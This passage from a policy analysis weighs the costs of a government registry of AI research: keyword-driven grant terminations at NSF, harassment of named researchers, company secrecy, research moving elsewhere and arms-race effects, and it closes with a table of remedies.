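Most of the mistakes in the blog's sample came from a sentence about outreach to women or minorities at the end of an otherwise ordinary abstract. NSF requires applicants to explain how their work will benefit society, and broadening participation in science is one accepted answer. ProPublica also traced some of the keywords to a program description that NSF had written during President Trump's first term. An AI registry could create the same problem if it required every researcher to describe how a project could cause harm, because an honest answer would give a hostile reader something to search for.

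Undark (2025) reported in February that NSF did not appear to have acted on the Senate list, although researchers were already worried. In April NSF terminated more than 1,000 grants. Thimons (2025), in *Tidy Tuesday*, analyzed 1,041 of them and found 469, or 45%, on the list. Schwartz (2025), in *National Science Foundation Cancels More Than 400 STEM Grants*, put the share at slightly more than half. Both used the volunteers' database of terminated grants, and their figures may differ because they used different versions of it.

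By Thimons's count, NSF had terminated about 13% of the grants on the Senate list, compared with about 2% of the other grants from the same period. The difference doesn't prove that officials worked from the list, because they could have searched for the same subjects independently. But in July 2026, in a lawsuit by University of California researchers, NSF told the court that it had based its search terms on the committee's report and had not assessed the grants individually, according to Higher Ed Dive. The committee's keywords therefore probably mattered more than its list of grants, which would also explain why so many of the terminated grants were not on the list.

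Higher Ed Dive found in the court documents that NIH, the Defense Department and the National Endowment for the Humanities also used keyword searches. Physics Today's *A crowdsourced database tracks US science grant cancellations* counted 1,552 canceled NSF grants by the end of August 2025, with about $860 million still unpaid. Another 417 may have had their funding restored. In July 2026 a federal judge ruled that the administration could not cancel existing grants just because they did not match its new priorities.

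The Senate staff used an existing database, so someone could compile a similar list of AI projects without a registry. A registry would make this easier, though, because the government would already have labeled certain projects as dangerous. Within weeks, NIH's list of projects that might be gain-of-function research became a list of projects to suspend. Public records also helped people defend the grants. A blogger and a newsroom could check the Senate's claims because anyone could read the abstracts, and they could not have done so with a secret list.

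A law creating an AI registry should forbid agencies from suspending or ending an award solely because of a keyword or a registry mark. An official would have to read the file and give the researcher a specific written reason. This would not take long. The blogger read 100 abstracts in an hour, so one person could have read the Senate's whole list in about 35 hours. An administration could still invent reasons, but a court could test them.

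### Threats against named researchers

Publicity can also put individuals in danger. Cruz's report singled out the work of Tammie Visintainer, a professor of science education at San José State University. Her dean asked her to report any threats, and she took her name off her office door, according to WBHM's *Sen. Ted Cruz’s list of ‘woke’ science includes self-driving cars*. Open Campus' *The Dispatch* (2026) reports that some professors in North Carolina fear that strangers will publish their private details, now that the state's public universities must post course syllabi online.

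In 2021 the journal *Nature* surveyed 321 scientists who had spoken publicly about COVID-19, and 15% said they had received death threats. People with bad experiences may have been more likely to answer. Most of them had become visible through the media, so the survey can't show how much a grant database adds to the danger. NIH has published the names of its grant holders for decades, and the vast majority have probably never received a threat. The risk seems to rise sharply when a politician or activist singles out one researcher, and an official label marking the work as dangerous would make that easier.

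Removing names from the registry would achieve little if anyone could look up the same award in NSF's database. The registry could instead list the funding office as the contact for complaints, and leave out students, junior staff and room numbers. If police or university security confirms a serious threat, the government should be able to hide the researcher's name in all its award databases at once.

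### Company secrets and government contracts

Companies worry about leaks even when only legislators can read their information. Under the 2025 export licensing law, Congress receives a confidential yearly report on certain sales. In Export Compliance Daily's *Lawyer*, the trade lawyer Luciano Racco warned that a leak could damage a company's reputation before the company could go to court. He also expected slower licensing and more congressional investigations, and thought companies might become more cautious about applying for licenses.

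This was one lawyer's forecast, made before the first report was due. Much of it concerns scrutiny rather than stolen secrets, and scrutiny was the purpose of the law, because members of Congress thought the Commerce Department was approving too many sales of advanced technology to China. If a company drops a sale because it could not defend the sale to a committee, the law has worked as intended. The cost comes from harmless sales that companies abandon to avoid scrutiny.

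Some people similarly argue that companies will stop doing research for the government if it publishes too much about them. When GAO asked 12 companies in 2017 why they avoided Pentagon business, their complaints included slow contracting, complicated rules and fear of losing intellectual property. That fear is a reason to protect code and technical data, but less of a reason to hide a company's name or the value of its agreement. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI signed agreements that the Pentagon announced. A startup with a single product may be more sensitive to disclosure, since even the title of its project could reveal its plans.

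The funder should tell companies which fields will be public before they bid, so that none of them agrees to a project without knowing that it will have to publish something valuable. The confidential tier should also record who opens each entry, so that investigators could start with a short list of readers after a leak. An agency could compare the number of bidders before and after the rules change to find out whether disclosure drives companies away.

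### Research that moves elsewhere

Some researchers might respond to a registry by seeking funding from a company or foundation, sending their riskiest experiments to a partner abroad, or looking for an agency that would classify the project. The cost of the paperwork is unlikely to cause this, since a four-hour entry costs $300 and the median grant in Thimons's data was about $356,000. But if an entry also raised the chance of losing the whole grant by two percentage points, the expected loss would be about $7,100, more than 20 times the cost of the paperwork.

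Funding bans can move research to other funders. In 2001 President Bush limited federal funding for human embryonic stem cell research to existing cell lines. Private donors paid for new lines at Harvard, and in 2004 Californians voted to provide $3 billion in state funding. The July 2026 pathogen policy could have a similar effect. The U.S. Government declares in it that the riskiest research should not happen "domestically or abroad in any circumstance", but refusing to pay for an experiment doesn't stop a foreign government from paying for it.

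A duty to report is much weaker than a ban, so the stem cell example probably overstates the effect a registry would have. There is some evidence that institutions and researchers avoid work that carries legal or compliance risk. The National Academies found that some small and medium-sized institutions turn down research with even a slight compliance risk. Ithaka S+R (2026), a higher education research organization, found that 20% of the researchers it surveyed had avoided certain topics because of state laws and policies. The figure was 29% in states with laws on "divisive concepts" or similar subjects. But those laws restrict what people may teach or study. Neither finding shows what happens when a researcher only has to report a project, or whether someone else did the avoided work.

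A government could measure how much research a registry displaces by looking at the funders that scientists name in their papers. Suppose federal agencies support 60% of papers on reportable AI topics before the registry opens and 50% five years later, while their share of papers on similar, unreportable topics stays the same. Displacement would be the most likely explanation for the drop. This method would miss research that moved into a classified program or a company that doesn't publish, which is the displacement that matters most for safety.

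The best remedy is to apply similar rules wherever the work moves. A classified annex with the same fields would leave little reason to move a project to a secret budget to avoid reporting. The pathogen policy already requires institutions with federal life sciences money to report dangerous work that others fund. An AI law could copy this, though it would still not cover companies without federal awards. RAND's working paper describes a Senate bill, the Risky Research Act, that would extend review of dangerous biology to research without federal funding. An equivalent for AI would meet much stronger opposition because private companies do most AI research. Foreign laboratories would not be covered unless an American institution was funding them.

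### Whether published spending speeds up a race

A government that sees a rival spending heavily on AI may spend more itself. In January 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to invest $500 billion in American data centers. A few weeks later President Macron announced €109 billion of AI investment in France and compared it to the American plan. Schwartz recalls that the Soviet launch of Sputnik in 1957 similarly led the United States to spend more on science education. A database of research grants would get far less attention than these spectacular public events.

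Secrecy can also drive a race, because governments tend to fear the worst. In the late 1950s many American officials and politicians believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States expanded its own program. Satellite photographs later showed the Soviets had only a handful of these missiles ready to launch. The $70 billion figure for Chinese AI spending caused a similar but smaller scare, and Acharya and Arnold could challenge it because China had published some of its budgets and grants.

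The effect of publishing a spending figure depends partly on what the rival believed before. If Chinese officials think the United States spends $10 billion a year on public AI research, an official total of $4 billion should calm them a little. If they think it spends $1 billion, the same total could alarm them. They may also disbelieve the total, and would presumably wonder about secret American programs, as American analysts did about China's.

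Individual entries could seem more threatening to other countries than spending totals do. The American registry's totals would show that medicine receives the largest share of federal AI money, which is unlikely to worry a rival. But officials who want a bigger budget will choose the most frightening entries, and one on controlling swarms of armed drones could appear in a speech to the Chinese leadership. American researchers have similarly used Chinese military notices to argue for tighter limits on chip exports.

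Disclosure would probably add little risk for the United States, because the government already publishes a yearly total for AI research and long descriptions of many military programs. Adding a single total for classified AI research would leave rivals with less to guess about. If two governments published comparable figures on the same day, neither would have to go first, and each could ask the other about surprising changes.

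### Comparing the costs

Political targeting deserves the most care when legislators draft a disclosure law, because it has already happened on a large scale with ordinary award records.

| Cost | Who bears it | Strength of evidence | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paperwork | Researchers and universities, especially small ones | Good that the existing burden is heavy; the cost of a new registry is a rough estimate | Fill in known facts automatically, assess only likely awards in full, and remove an old form |
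| Information hazards | The public, if someone misuses the information | Weak for lists of awards; stronger for detailed methods | Keep methods and locations confidential, and review the list as a whole |
| Political targeting | Researchers, students and people who would benefit from the work | Strong, from the Senate list and NSF's statements in court | Forbid terminations based on keywords or marks alone, and require individual reasons |
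| Harassment | Named researchers and their families | Good that it happens; weak on how much award databases contribute | Give an office as the contact, and hide names everywhere after a serious threat |
| Lost commercial secrets | Companies, and agencies that lose bidders | Weak, mostly forecasts and companies' own complaints | Settle the public fields before bidding, and record who reads the rest |
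| Displacement | The public, which loses oversight of the work | Good for funding bans; weak for reporting duties | Apply similar rules to classified work and to other funders' projects at the same institution |
| Faster races | Everyone, including people in other countries | Weak, with historical examples on both sides | Publish a classified total, and exchange figures with rivals |
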